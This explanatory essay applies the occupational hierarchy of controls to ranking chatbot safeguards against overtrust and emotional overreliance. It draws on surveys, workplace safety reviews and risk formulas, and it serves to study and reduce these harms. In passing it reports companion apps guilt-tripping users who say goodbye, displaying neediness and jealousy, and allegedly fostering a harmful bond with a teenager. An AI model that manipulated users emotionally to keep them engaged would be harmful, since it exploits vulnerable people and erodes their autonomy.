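# Ranking safeguards against overtrust in chatbots and emotional attachment to them by the hierarchy of controls

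## The two harms and the five levels of protection

Workplace safety specialists use a ranking called the hierarchy of controls to choose between protective measures. It has five levels, from top to bottom: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Measures near the top remove a danger or seal it off, while those near the bottom depend on people behaving carefully around it. The version most people see comes from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency within the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

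Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also come with protective measures. A line under the text box may warn of mistakes, and a pop-up may remind users that they are not talking to a person. A company can also set an age limit or train its model to express uncertainty. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates chatbots has to choose among these measures, and the hierarchy is one way to compare them. The two harms at issue are that people accept wrong answers and that they come to depend on a chatbot emotionally in ways that hurt them.

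### Accepting a wrong answer

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how many millilitres of fever syrup to give his two-year-old. Pharmacies sell the syrup in two strengths. The chatbot gives the right dose for the weaker one, but he has the stronger one, so the child gets twice the proper dose. The label would have shown him the mistake, but he doesn't check it because the answer is fluent and specific and the chatbot's earlier answers were fine.

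Overtrust is trusting a chatbot more than its reliability warrants. Overreliance is the resulting behaviour of accepting a wrong or harmful output. In the example, the father already overtrusted the chatbot before he asked his question, as his habit of not checking showed, and he overrelied on it when he measured out the syrup. The distinction matters because a safeguard can change the attitude or the behaviour without changing the other. A warning that makes people more suspicious of all chatbot output may lead them to reject good answers along with bad ones. A prompt to read the strength off the bottle would catch this error whatever the father thinks of chatbots.

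Overreliance of this kind has a fairly clear threshold, which is crossed when a user accepts output that is wrong or harmful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this threshold from earlier research on people who make decisions with AI help. Experimenters can test whether a safeguard lowers the rate of overreliance by giving people answers with known errors and counting how many errors they accept.

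The father can apply this test only in hindsight, though, since he wouldn't act on the answer if he knew at the counter that it was wrong. Nor does accepting a single error prove overtrust. Someone who follows a source that is right 999 times in 1,000 will occasionally act on a wrong answer, which may be bad luck, and relying on the source may still be a sensible use of time. He can check the answer, but the research that Nguyen and colleagues review found that people rely on a system more when its work is harder to check.

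### Attachment and emotional overreliance

A user is emotionally attached to a chatbot when they feel affection for it, look forward to talking with it and would miss it. This attachment forms most readily with companion chatbots, which a company designs, or a user adopts, for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Researchers most often study Replika and Character.AI, but some people use a general-purpose assistant as a companion.

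Attachment alone is not a harm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that affection for an AI, even intimacy with it, can be meaningful to a person without undermining their well-being or autonomy. The research they review is mixed. Some users credit a companion chatbot with easing loneliness or suicidal thoughts, while other work associates companion use with lower well-being among regular users. In practice, if attachment were defined as a harm, a widower who talks to a chatbot most evenings and still sees his daughter on Sundays would count as harmed, and a change that made him care less about the chatbot would count as a success even if it left him lonelier.

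Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support and for managing their feelings. The harm is emotional overreliance, which means turning to an AI in a way that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. Use is compulsive when the user has trouble ending the conversation. It is exclusive when the chatbot is their main means of coping, or when they increasingly put it ahead of other people. It reduces autonomy when they hand important judgments over to the system.

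An answer about the syrup can be checked against the correct dose, but emotional support has no such standard. A threshold for intensity, say in hours per week, would mean deciding how much comfort from a machine is too much. Nguyen and colleagues decline to pick a number and look for patterns of behaviour instead. This makes the judgment slower and easier to dispute, because a pattern can only show up over many messages.

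Nguyen and colleagues tried the approach on 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' individual messages. Observable harm to the person or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Since most conversations with such behaviour contained no visible harm, they treat the behaviours as indicators of risk, not as harm in themselves.

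It's unclear how reassuring the lower number is. A transcript may not show lost sleep or a lapsed friendship. The histories were also short. Among the 63 participants whose files had usable dates, the median history spanned about a tenth of a day, which is hardly long enough for dependence to develop. People who agree to donate their chats may also differ from those who don't. The figures therefore can't be read as rates for companion users in general.

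Severe cases are known from other records, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. His mother claims that he had formed a strong bond with a persona on Character.AI, withdrawn from his offline activities and come to see the chatbot as a romantic partner. Some users of the companion app Soulmate described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping caused by losing the app when it shut down.

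### Hazard, exposure and control

In workplace safety, a hazard is the thing or condition that can cause harm, not the harm itself. Exposure is contact between a person and the hazard. Safety specialists measure it by how often it happens, how long it lasts and how intense it is. A control, or safeguard, is any measure meant to remove the hazard or reduce the harm it does.

In the syrup case, the hazard is a wrong answer that looks just like a right one, the exposure is the father reading it, and the harm is the overdose. The hazard in emotional overreliance is harder to identify. It is roughly whatever in the product pushes the user's affection towards dependence, not the affection itself. Nguyen and colleagues give the example that one supportive reply may be appropriate, while a long run of replies that encourage someone to withdraw from other people may deepen the overreliance.

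The two hazards therefore differ in how exposure turns into harm. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to take a wrong dose can be injured the first time, while emotional dependence builds up with use, like hearing loss from a noisy machine. A cap on daily use is a plausible safeguard against dependence but does very little about overtrust.

Surveys of chatbot use are, in these terms, rough measures of exposure. They count people who come into contact with a possible hazard, most of whom may be unharmed. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. The table gives the shares of all adults, including non-users, who ever turn to chatbots for three relevant purposes. The overall figures are from Pew Research Center's *Search and work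 are the most common uses for chatbots*, and the figures by age group are from its *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

| Purpose | All US adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 20% | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 4% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Other surveys report much higher rates of social use, and differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with chatbots, a category that includes anyone who has used one for social, emotional or personal purposes. Many of these people might not tell a pollster that they use a chatbot "for companionship". The Center then questioned 1,000 of them in May 2026. Of these, 38%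 agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, which is a fair sign of attachment. Only 11% would rather talk to the chatbot than to friends or family, while 59% preferred friends or family. The 11% figure is the closest to a measure of exclusive use, though people who prefer a chatbot may still spend time with others.

The largest recent study of young people, published by the polling company Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab in November 2026, covered people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look something up, according to Gault (2026) in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, but *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), an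 article from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives the exact count as 15,925. The article also notes that Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, meaning it did not draw respondents at random from the population. The 33% is therefore a decent indication of how common companion use is, but a poor basis for fine comparisons.

Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers caution that they can't tell whether lonely people seek out AI, whether AI companionship affects people's social lives, or whether something else lies behind both. One further figure limits how bleak a reading the study can bear: in the median country 93% of respondents had a close in-person friend. Even if every one of the remaining 7% used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the companion users. (The sum is rough, since it mixes a median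 across countries with an overall share.)

Surveys that ask narrower questions get different figures. Surveys by the research institute RAND found that the share of US adolescents and young adults who ask chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from around 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

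Overreliance on answers is harder to survey because people can't report errors they never noticed. The closest measure is self-reported dependence. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 39% of US chatbot users thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

### The five levels

In a print shop whose solvent-based inks give off a harmful vapour, the hazard is the solvent, and the printers' exposure is the vapour they breathe. The five levels, in the order CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* gives them, would apply roughly as follows.

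1. Elimination removes the hazard, so that no exposure to it can occur. The shop stops printing its catalogue and sends customers a file.
2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with a safer alternative. The shop switches to plant-based inks, which is CDC's own example. A substitute can bring risks of its own, so CDC advises comparing the new risks with the old ones first.
3. Engineering controls are built-in features that block or reduce exposure with little or no action by the person they protect. An extraction hood over the press draws the vapour away. The best of them are part of the original design, act at the source, resist tampering and don't get in the way of the work.
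4. Administrative controls are rules, notices, schedules and training, which work by changing how people behave. The manager rotates staff so that nobody spends a full shift at the press.
5. Personal protective equipment (PPE) is gear that each exposed person must use correctly and every time. The printers wear respirators.

The order reflects how much effort each level requires from people. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls rank higher because, in CDC's words, they work "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and PPE take continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. Twenty printers who each work 230 shifts a year have to put on a respirator 4,600 times, and each time somebody can forget, fit it badly or decide that the job is too short to bother. Someone has to install and maintain the hood, and people can neglect it too, but there are far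 fewer occasions when one person's lapse leaves a printer unprotected.

Elimination and substitution are often the hardest measures to fit into an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. Engineering controls can cost more upfront but tend to cost less to run, especially where they protect many workers at once. Although PPE seems cheap, it can become expensive over the years.

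A low-ranked measure can still be useful. CDC tells employers to provide PPE while better controls are under development, and wherever other controls can't reduce exposure to a safe level. A shop might well use the hood, the rota and the respirators together, with each reducing some of the risk that the others leave. CDC ranks the controls by "general effectiveness", so an excellent training scheme may still protect workers better than a badly designed hood.

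### Why apply the ranking to chatbots

Many chatbot safeguards are notices or advice telling users to check important information, remember that they are talking to an AI, or consider taking a break. These appear to belong in the bottom two levels, because even a reminder delivered by software does nothing until the user acts on it. NIOSH's reasoning suggests that they will provide weak protection.

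The results may be even worse than that, because overtrust and emotional overreliance both reduce the effort that the lower levels need. The father who most needs to check the dose is the one who sees no reason to. Someone who can't stop talking to a companion chatbot is likely to struggle to follow advice to talk to it less. By contrast, solvent vapour, at least at ordinary levels, doesn't make a printer less willing to wear a respirator.

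The ranking also raises the question of who is in a position to act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks anonymously over three rounds. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are opinions about who ought to act on risks that go well beyond chatbots, and they can't show that one kind of safeguard works better than another. But they give some reason not to rely on safeguards that leave the work to the user, when a developer can change a model once for everyone who uses it.

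The analogy is imperfect, partly because chatbots also benefit the people they can harm. A printer gains nothing from breathing solvent, but the father wants the right answers, which come from the same product as the wrong ones. Among the companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 59% agreed that AI gives them the support they need. A sensible comparison of safeguards therefore has to count what users lose when a chatbot is taken away.

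The other difference is that an employer assesses the hazards in a workplace, trains people to use their protective equipment and can insist that they wear it. Nobody does this for the father at the kitchen counter, so measures that depend on his own care may well protect him less than respirators protect the printers.

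## How well the ranking holds up in workplaces

According to the hierarchy of controls, a guard fitted to a saw should prevent more injuries than a lecture about the saw. Researchers can check such predictions against injury records. If the ranking failed in factories and hospitals, there would be little reason to trust it for chatbots. It mostly holds, but the evidence supports fewer levels than the usual five, and that evidence is much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

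### Accidents

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 safety measures. Sixteen of the studies randomly assigned groups of workers to a measure. Another 30 compared the change in a group that got the measure with the change in one that didn't, and the other 54 tracked injuries over time, before and after the measure was introduced. Of the 120 measures, 35 were in health and social care, which is partly why so many of the results concern needle injuries.

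Where studies were similar enough, the reviewers pooled their results into an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an injury with the measure by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the odds. The table gives pooled results from studies with a comparison group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

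| Measure | Follow-up | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 12 months | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) |
| Programmes aimed at both individuals and the organisation | Up to 12 months | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) |
| Counselling and group discussion | Up to 12 months | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) |
| Teaching and education | Up to 12 months | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) |
| Enforcement of safety law | 1 to 3 years | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) |
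| Physical training | Up to 12 months | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) |

Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that the results agree with the hierarchy, but the top row is less certain than it looks. It pools at most three measures, and the one randomised trial with the same follow-up, of safety needles on hospital wards, gave a ratio of 0.72 with a range from 0.29 to 1.83. The reviewers base their confidence in engineering controls at least as much on studies that tracked injuries for one to three years, which they rate as strong evidence of a moderate effect.

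Two studies of loggers in West Virginia show the contrast the hierarchy predicts. Bell studied companies that had started using feller-bunchers, machines that take over some of the most dangerous chainsaw work. Their odds of injury were about a quarter of those in the rest of the industry (0.27). Bell and Grushecky later studied a state programme that gave company representatives eight hours of training, followed by site visits and incentives. It had no detectable effect (a ratio of 1.00), but the range of 0.44 to 2.27 is too wide to rule out an effect. Companies that can afford a feller-buncher may also differ from their competitors in other ways.

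Other comparisons fit the ranking less clearly. Gregersen and colleagues tried four ways of changing what drivers did at a Swedish telephone company. Group discussions (0.53), driver training (0.60) and a bonus that shrank with each accident (0.72) all seemed to reduce accidents, although drivers on the bonus scheme may just have reported fewer of them. A campaign of meetings, films and pamphlets did not help (1.39). In the hospital trial of safety needles, van der Molen and colleagues also tested a one-hour interactive presentation on needle injuries. It did better than the needles (0.45 against 0.72), though neither result was statistically significant. In a comparison by Banco and colleagues, a safer box cutter did better than training in how to use box cutters, but that result was not significant either.

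Even a very good engineering control may leave most of the harm in place. Grimmond and colleagues studied a redesigned hospital bin for used needles and blades. The redesign cut the odds of injury from the bins by 82%, but the odds of any needle or blade injury by only 15%, because most of these injuries happen away from the bins.

### Controls that need a decision

Dyreborg and colleagues found that controls had larger effects when they worked without a "decision-to-use", their term for the choice that someone must make before a control protects anyone. This is the finding that matters most for chatbots.

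Engineering controls protect workers less when staff can carry on without using them. In studies by Smollen and colleagues and by Whitby and colleagues, hospitals introduced needle safety devices and removed the old devices. Needle injuries fell by 80% in the first study and 51% in the second. Reddy and Emery studied a Texas hospital that supplied safer syringes but left the old ones within reach, and injuries fell by 22%. Mobile lifts for moving patients are also an engineering control, but Schoenfisch and colleagues found that they had no effect at a medical centre because staff seldom used them.

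The statistics are less convincing than the examples. In studies with a comparison group, controls that needed no decision had a pooled odds ratio of 0.31, but the review has no matching figure for controls that did need one. Studies that tracked injuries over time cover both kinds, and their estimates were almost equal, at 0.58 without a decision and 0.55 with one. Dyreborg and colleagues still read these figures as favouring controls that need no decision. The range for those controls is much narrower (0.46–0.71 against 0.30–1.01), which makes the estimate more certain but doesn't show a larger effect.

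The most direct test is a randomised trial by Prunet and colleagues, which compared ordinary catheters with two safety versions, one with a guard that closed by itself and one with a guard that staff had to trigger. The self-closing version kept blood off the surroundings best, but the published figures are not enough to calculate by how much. The principle is plausible and several hospitals illustrate it, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

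An employer can also take the decision away from workers by enforcing a rule. Bull studied a Norwegian metalworking site that made eye protection compulsory and dismissed anyone who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell by 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement lasted through ten years of follow-up. This is a before-and-after record from a single site with no comparison group, but few engineering controls in the review did better. Safety glasses belong to the bottom level of the hierarchy, and they presumably worked here because of the threat of dismissal.

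### What training can do

Training alone has a poor record. The pooled result for teaching was weak, and Monforton and Windsor found that a US rule requiring training for surface miners did not meaningfully reduce injuries. Dyreborg and colleagues nevertheless warn employers against dropping training. They conclude that it doesn't work "in the absence of other efforts", which leaves it an essential part of making other measures work. For instance, the hospitals that removed their old needles first taught staff to use the new ones.

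The reviewers suggest that training often disappoints because it is meant to prevent every kind of injury and doesn't address a particular hazard. That can't be the whole explanation, since two of the three studies behind the pooled figure for teaching were specifically about needle injuries. But both had serious flaws, so they are not strong evidence against well-targeted teaching.

### Gaps in the accident evidence

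The review supports a split between changing the workplace and instructing the worker, but it can't support all five levels because Dyreborg and colleagues treat elimination and substitution as kinds of engineering control. They also put double surgical gloves and a new firefighters' uniform in that category. Both gave good results, with odds ratios of 0.33 for punctured gloves and 0.36 for leg burns, but most safety specialists would call them personal protective equipment because workers wear them. The reviewers found only two studies of administrative controls, in their narrower sense of policies and procedures, which was too few to judge them.

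The reviewers also rated 42% of the 120 evaluations as low in quality and couldn't check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Their searches ended in July 2015, years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. The review covers sudden accidents and excludes diseases that develop over long exposure, as well as accidents that cause only mental injury.

### Noise

Research on noise helps to fill one of those gaps, because noise damages hearing over years. Exposure is also easy to measure, so researchers can see how a control changes it without waiting for people to lose their hearing. *Interventions to prevent hearing loss caused by noise at work* (2017), from Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, covers 29 studies published up to October 2016.

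Earmuffs and earplugs reduced workers' noise exposure by about 20 decibels (dB) on average, although Cochrane grades this evidence as low quality. Each 10 dB reduction cuts sound energy to a tenth, so a 20 dB protector lets through a hundredth of it.

Training has had mixed results. In two randomised trials with 140 participants, people who had learned how to insert earplugs got 8.59 dB more protection than people who hadn't, so about a seventh as much sound energy got past the plugs. In another randomised trial, on-site training sessions changed workers' noise exposure by 0.14 dB compared with information alone, with a margin of error of about 2.5 dB either way. The earplug training taught a physical skill needed to make a device work, while the on-site sessions tried to lower exposure by telling people about noise.

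Persuading people to wear protection is harder still. *A systematic review of the interventions to promote the wearing of hearing protection* (El Dib, Atallah and colleagues, 2007) found only two randomised trials. In one of them, a 30-minute computer programme tailored to each worker's risks did no better than a video.

Cochrane's reviewers found no controlled studies of engineering controls outside the laboratory. They did find 107 case reports of employers who bought quieter machines, put panels around noisy ones or moved them away from people, with noise reductions of 11.1 to 19.7 dB. None of these reports had a comparison group or measured workers' exposure over time, so the reviewers drew no conclusions from them. The best-studied measure against noise therefore comes from the bottom of the hierarchy. Taken at face value, the figures show earmuffs reducing noise as much as the best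 engineering controls, so the argument for quieter machines has to be that people take earmuffs off.

### The arithmetic of taking protection off

The share of a hazard that still reaches someone who uses protection part of the time is

residual share = u + (1 − u) × r

where u is the share of exposure during which the person is unprotected, and r is the share that gets through while the protection is on. The first term is what arrives during the gaps, and the second is what leaks through the rest of the time.

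*Removal of hearing protectors severely reduces protection*, a guide from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives an example with 25 dB protectors. A reduction of 25 dB lets through about 0.32% of the sound energy, so r is 0.0032. If a worker takes the protectors off for 2 minutes in an hour, u is 2/60, or 0.0333. The residual share is then 0.0333 + 0.9667 × 0.0032, or 0.0364, which is a reduction of about 14 dB instead of 25.

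Almost all of the remaining exposure comes from the two minutes without the protector. A protector that let nothing through would raise the protection only from 14.4 to 14.8 dB if the worker still took it off for two minutes. Cutting the time without it to one minute would raise the protection to 17 dB, even with the ordinary protector. HSE points out that no protector worn for half the time can give more than 3 dB of protection. The same arithmetic holds for any protection that people use only some of the time, including a chatbot user's own checking.

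Although the fall from 25 to 14 dB is nearly half, the protectors still block about 96% of the sound energy with the two-minute gap, compared with 99.7% when worn without a break. But more than 11 times as much energy gets through. Which figure matters depends on how loud the workplace is. If workers in a 100 dB workshop take their protectors off for the same share of a whole shift, their average exposure rises from 75 dB to about 86 dB, just over the 85 dB that Cochrane's reviewers use as a benchmark for risk. In a 95 dB workshop, it rises from 70 dB to about 81 dB, which is still below the benchmark.

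By this reckoning, making a machine 15 dB quieter protects hearing better than a 25 dB earmuff that comes off for two minutes an hour. This is a calculation rather than a field result, but long-term studies of hearing fit it fairly well. Within hearing protection programmes, workers who used their protectors better had lower odds of hearing loss than those who used them worse (odds ratio 0.40). But the average programme did not clearly protect people. In three long-term studies, workers in such programmes lost 1.8 dB more hearing at a high pitch than people who worked without noise. The margin of error runs from no extra loss to a loss of 4.2 dB, and five years at 85 dB would cause the latter. Cochrane's reviewers rate most of this evidence as very low quality.

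### Where the order came from

The ranking is older than most of this evidence. In *What is a safety ‘control’?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2026) trace an early version to the US National Safety Council, which advised employers in a 1955 manual to remove a hazard if they could, guard it if they couldn't, and otherwise protect the operator. They conclude that the hierarchy still rests more on professional consensus than on data. Much of their case comes from Barnett, who found 21 different versions of the hierarchy in 66 publications since 1952 and judged that such rankings generally lack a scientific foundation. Even the number of levels varies, since one American standard makes warnings a separate level above other administrative controls. In *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022) note that national institutes in Australia,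 Canada, Denmark and the US recommend the hierarchy, although it has drawn little scientific interest.

The criticism is fair about the ranking's history and finer steps, but it goes too far if it means that there are no data. Raheemy and colleagues don't cite Dyreborg and colleagues' review. The two reviews can be reconciled, because experts guessed the order and later studies supported its main division without testing the rest.

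At least one comparison contradicts the hierarchy's finer steps. *Sustainable solutions to mitigate occupational heat strain*, a review of reviews on keeping workers cool, ranks measures that cool the surroundings first, as the hierarchy would. But it ranks cooling vests and ventilated clothing second, ahead of administrative measures such as rest breaks and rescheduled tasks. This is possibly because a cooling vest feels good immediately, which gives people a reason to keep it on, while an earmuff is a nuisance to wear and its benefit appears only twenty years later. The same review warns that many of the most effective ways to cool workers are too expensive for employers to use.

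### Hospitals

People in healthcare have already tried to borrow the hierarchy from heavier industry. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied teams in four British hospitals who had trained in a method for finding hazards before anyone was harmed. The teams planned 42 measures for the hazards they found. By the NIOSH hierarchy, 35 (83%) were administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. In an earlier review of measures that hospitals took after accidents, 78% were administrative, so looking for hazards in advance didn't lead to stronger measures.

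Liberati and colleagues think the fault may lie with the hierarchy rather than with how hospitals choose safeguards, for three reasons. It sorts measures by their outward form, so a dull slideshow and a realistic team simulation both count as training and rank as weak. It doesn't account for how well a measure fits its hazard, and when staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may do more than new equipment. It also leaves out the conditions that decide whether any measure lasts in practice, such as support from managers and the respect of influential clinicians.

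The earplug trials support the first two objections, since a lesson in fitting the plugs reduced exposure far more than training about noise did. But Liberati and colleagues classified plans without measuring results, so their study can't show whether the 35 administrative measures made patients safer. They would prefer a scheme that sorts safeguards without ranking them. Such a scheme would avoid unfair rankings but give less help to a manager who has two untested proposals and money for one.

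The two researchers who classified the 42 measures agreed on 86% of them before discussing the rest. That is respectable, but they still disagreed about six measures, using definitions that many safety specialists treat as obvious.

Hospitals still use the hierarchy despite the criticism. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a national programme in England that encouraged patient-safety specialists to rank possible actions with it, and 483 of them completed the training. Patient-safety researchers have often reduced the hierarchy to three tiers. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a study of incident reports in mental healthcare, puts elimination and substitution together at the top, design controls in the middle and administrative controls at the bottom. This simplification seems sensible, because there is little evidence for separating the finer levels.

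### Psychological hazards at work

Stress and other psychological harms are the workplace harms most like emotional overreliance, but there is much less evidence on them. Many employers respond to stress by trying to help individual workers cope better. Such measures sit near the bottom of the hierarchy because they leave the source of the stress in place.

Fleming (2024), in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, used survey answers from 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to compare people who took part in common programmes of this kind with people who didn't. Participants were, on the whole, no better off. The hierarchy would predict this, but the workers were surveyed at only one point in time. If the most stressed workers are the most likely to sign up, a programme could help them and still leave them no better off than their colleagues.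 Fleming also doesn't compare the programmes with changes to the work itself, so a poor result for the bottom of the ranking doesn't prove that the top would do better.

Raheemy and colleagues exclude psychological and AI risks from their review. They point out that much of safety theory treats a control as something that stops dangerous energy from reaching a person, such as a guard around a spinning shaft. Bullying and overwork involve no such energy. Drawing on a hierarchy for psychological hazards by Kjærgaard and colleagues, they suggest that controls for these hazards often have to act on staffing, job design, managers' behaviour and organisational culture. This is a reasonable proposal about where to intervene, but nobody appears to have done for psychological hazards what Dyreborg and colleagues did for accidents.

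### What carries over to chatbots

The workplace evidence applies better to overtrust than to emotional overreliance. The syrup overdose was much like an accident, and Dyreborg and colleagues count acute poisoning among the accidents in their review. Their review doesn't cover emotional overreliance, both because the harm is mainly mental and because it builds up over many conversations. The noise studies cover slow harm but not mental harm, and Fleming's survey covers mental harm but can't establish cause. Ranking safeguards for companion chatbots by the hierarchy therefore relies mostly on its logic rather than on workplace evidence.

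One starting assumption can reasonably carry over from workplaces to chatbots. Of two untested safeguards, the one that protects people without their having to decide to use it is more likely to work. Whether a safeguard requires that decision matters more than which category it is put in. A safety setting that users must find and switch on is more like the unused patient lift than a machine guard, even though engineers built it. A company that offers a safer model but keeps the old one in the menu is doing what the Texas hospital did with its syringes.

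Workplace effect sizes can't carry over to chatbots. Hospitals cut needle injuries by half, but we can't infer from this how many wrong answers a redesigned chatbot would stop people from accepting. The full five-level order can't carry over either, because the workplace evidence hardly separates elimination from substitution, or administrative controls from protective equipment.

Compulsion also doesn't transfer well from workplaces to chatbots. The Norwegian employer could dismiss workers who went without safety glasses, but nobody has similar power over a chatbot user. Users who dislike a restriction in one chatbot can also switch to another within seconds, while workers usually can't replace a saw because they dislike its guard. Even a safeguard that requires no action from users works only while they keep using that chatbot, and workplace studies had little reason to measure how long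 people would stay.

For these reasons, a direct test of a chatbot safeguard should count for more than the safeguard's level in the hierarchy. Group discussion ranks near the bottom, but the odds of an accident fell by almost half among the Swedish drivers who met to discuss road safety.

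## How to decide which level a chatbot safeguard belongs to

When nobody has tested a chatbot safeguard directly, its level in the hierarchy is a clue to how well it will work. A safeguard's name rarely shows which level it belongs to. A "two-hour limit" can be a sentence in the terms of use, a message that the user closes with one tap, or a lock on the app, and these are unlikely to protect users equally well.

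Placing a safeguard takes three steps: naming the hazard, asking who must act for the safeguard to work, and checking how well it is built. The first two steps determine the level. The third helps estimate how strong the safeguard will be compared with others on the same level.

### Step 1: name the hazard

Nobody can tell whether a safeguard counts as elimination or substitution until they have said what the hazard is.

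For overtrust this is fairly easy. The hazard is a wrong answer that looks like a right one, and the harm it does over many answers is

expected harm = answers used × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted × cost per accepted error

"Answers used" means the answers people consult for some purpose, whether or not they act on them. Suppose parents ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about doses and it gets 5% of them wrong. The parents accept 60% of the wrong answers, and each one they accept costs £200 on average in doctors' time and lost work. They accept 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 30 wrong answers, which cost £6,000 in total.

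The formula closely follows the breakdown of risk in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, better known as Guide 51. In that guide, risk depends on the severity and probability of harm, and the probability depends on exposure, how often something hazardous happens, and people's chances of avoiding the harm. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, overreliance concerns how people judge and act on a system's output, not how often they use it. This is a reason to keep the amount of use separate from the share of errors accepted. For example, an engineer who consults a chatbot all day but tests every line of its code accepts few of its errors.

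Each kind of safeguard acts mainly on one factor.

| Factor | Safeguards that act on it |
|---|---|
| Answers used | Declining to give doses; blocking the chatbot on a school network; advising people to use it less |
| Error rate | A more accurate model; taking doses from a checked database |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | A warning under the text box; highlighting doubtful passages; a compulsory check against the label; lessons in checking answers |
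| Cost per accepted error | Telling parents the signs of an overdose and whom to call; a cooling-off period for purchases |

Safeguards that reduce the same risk factor can belong to different levels. Declining to give medication doses and advising people to use the chatbot less both reduce how many of its answers people use, but the advice doesn't protect a parent who ignores it.

The factors also affect one another. If a company cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, and parents relax and accept 75% of the wrong answers instead of 60%, they still accept 30 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers. A company that reports only a falling error rate therefore hasn't shown that the harm has fallen.

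An overall error rate doesn't show where the errors are. A rate of 5% could come from 900 easy questions with 1% wrong and 100 hard ones with 41% wrong, so that the hard questions produce 41 of the 50 errors. A safeguard that covers only those 100 could prevent most of the harm and would interrupt parents far less often than one that covers all 1,000. The formula also leaves out the harm of rejecting right answers. A warning that frightened parents into ignoring the chatbot entirely would get a perfect score, so a fair trial also has to count the right answers that parents reject.

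### Naming the hazard in emotional attachment

For emotional attachment, the hazard could be defined in at least three ways: as the companion product, as particular traits of it such as simulated affection, or as prolonged use. The choice can move a safeguard up or down the hierarchy. For example, an update that stops a companion chatbot from telling users that it loves them or has missed them could belong to a different level depending on whether the hazard is the product or its simulated affection.

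| Hazard | Level of the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The companion product | Substitution | A safer version replaces the old one |
| Simulated affection | Elimination | The chatbot no longer expresses affection |
| Prolonged use | Engineering control at best | Sessions may become shorter without any effort by the user, but long ones remain possible |

Treating the whole product as the hazard avoids having to identify which part of it causes harm. But it also counts every comforting conversation as exposure to a hazard, and it is hard to say which products qualify as hazards. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whether or not its designer intended it to. By that definition, a general-purpose assistant can be a companion for one user but not for another who only uses it to learn spreadsheets.

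Knox and colleagues argue for aiming safeguards at a chatbot's traits. Their causal graph runs from common causes, such as training a model to maximise engagement, through 18 potentially harmful traits to harms such as reduced autonomy. One trait is "high attachment anxiety", which covers neediness, jealousy and distress when the user is away. They cite an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues in which popular companion apps often responded to a user's goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at what they would miss. A developer could remove those replies without changing the rest of the product.

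Their definition of harm also suits this approach. A user is harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Making the second comparison requires identifying what a better design would change, which will usually be a trait.

However, there is little evidence that particular traits cause harm. Knox and colleagues included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, drew some of their examples from science fiction, and describe the causal links as hypotheses for others to test. Some traits probably both help and harm. Knox and colleagues worry that a companion that always likes its user may make people less tolerant of friction with other humans, but its constant warmth presumably also comforts lonely users.

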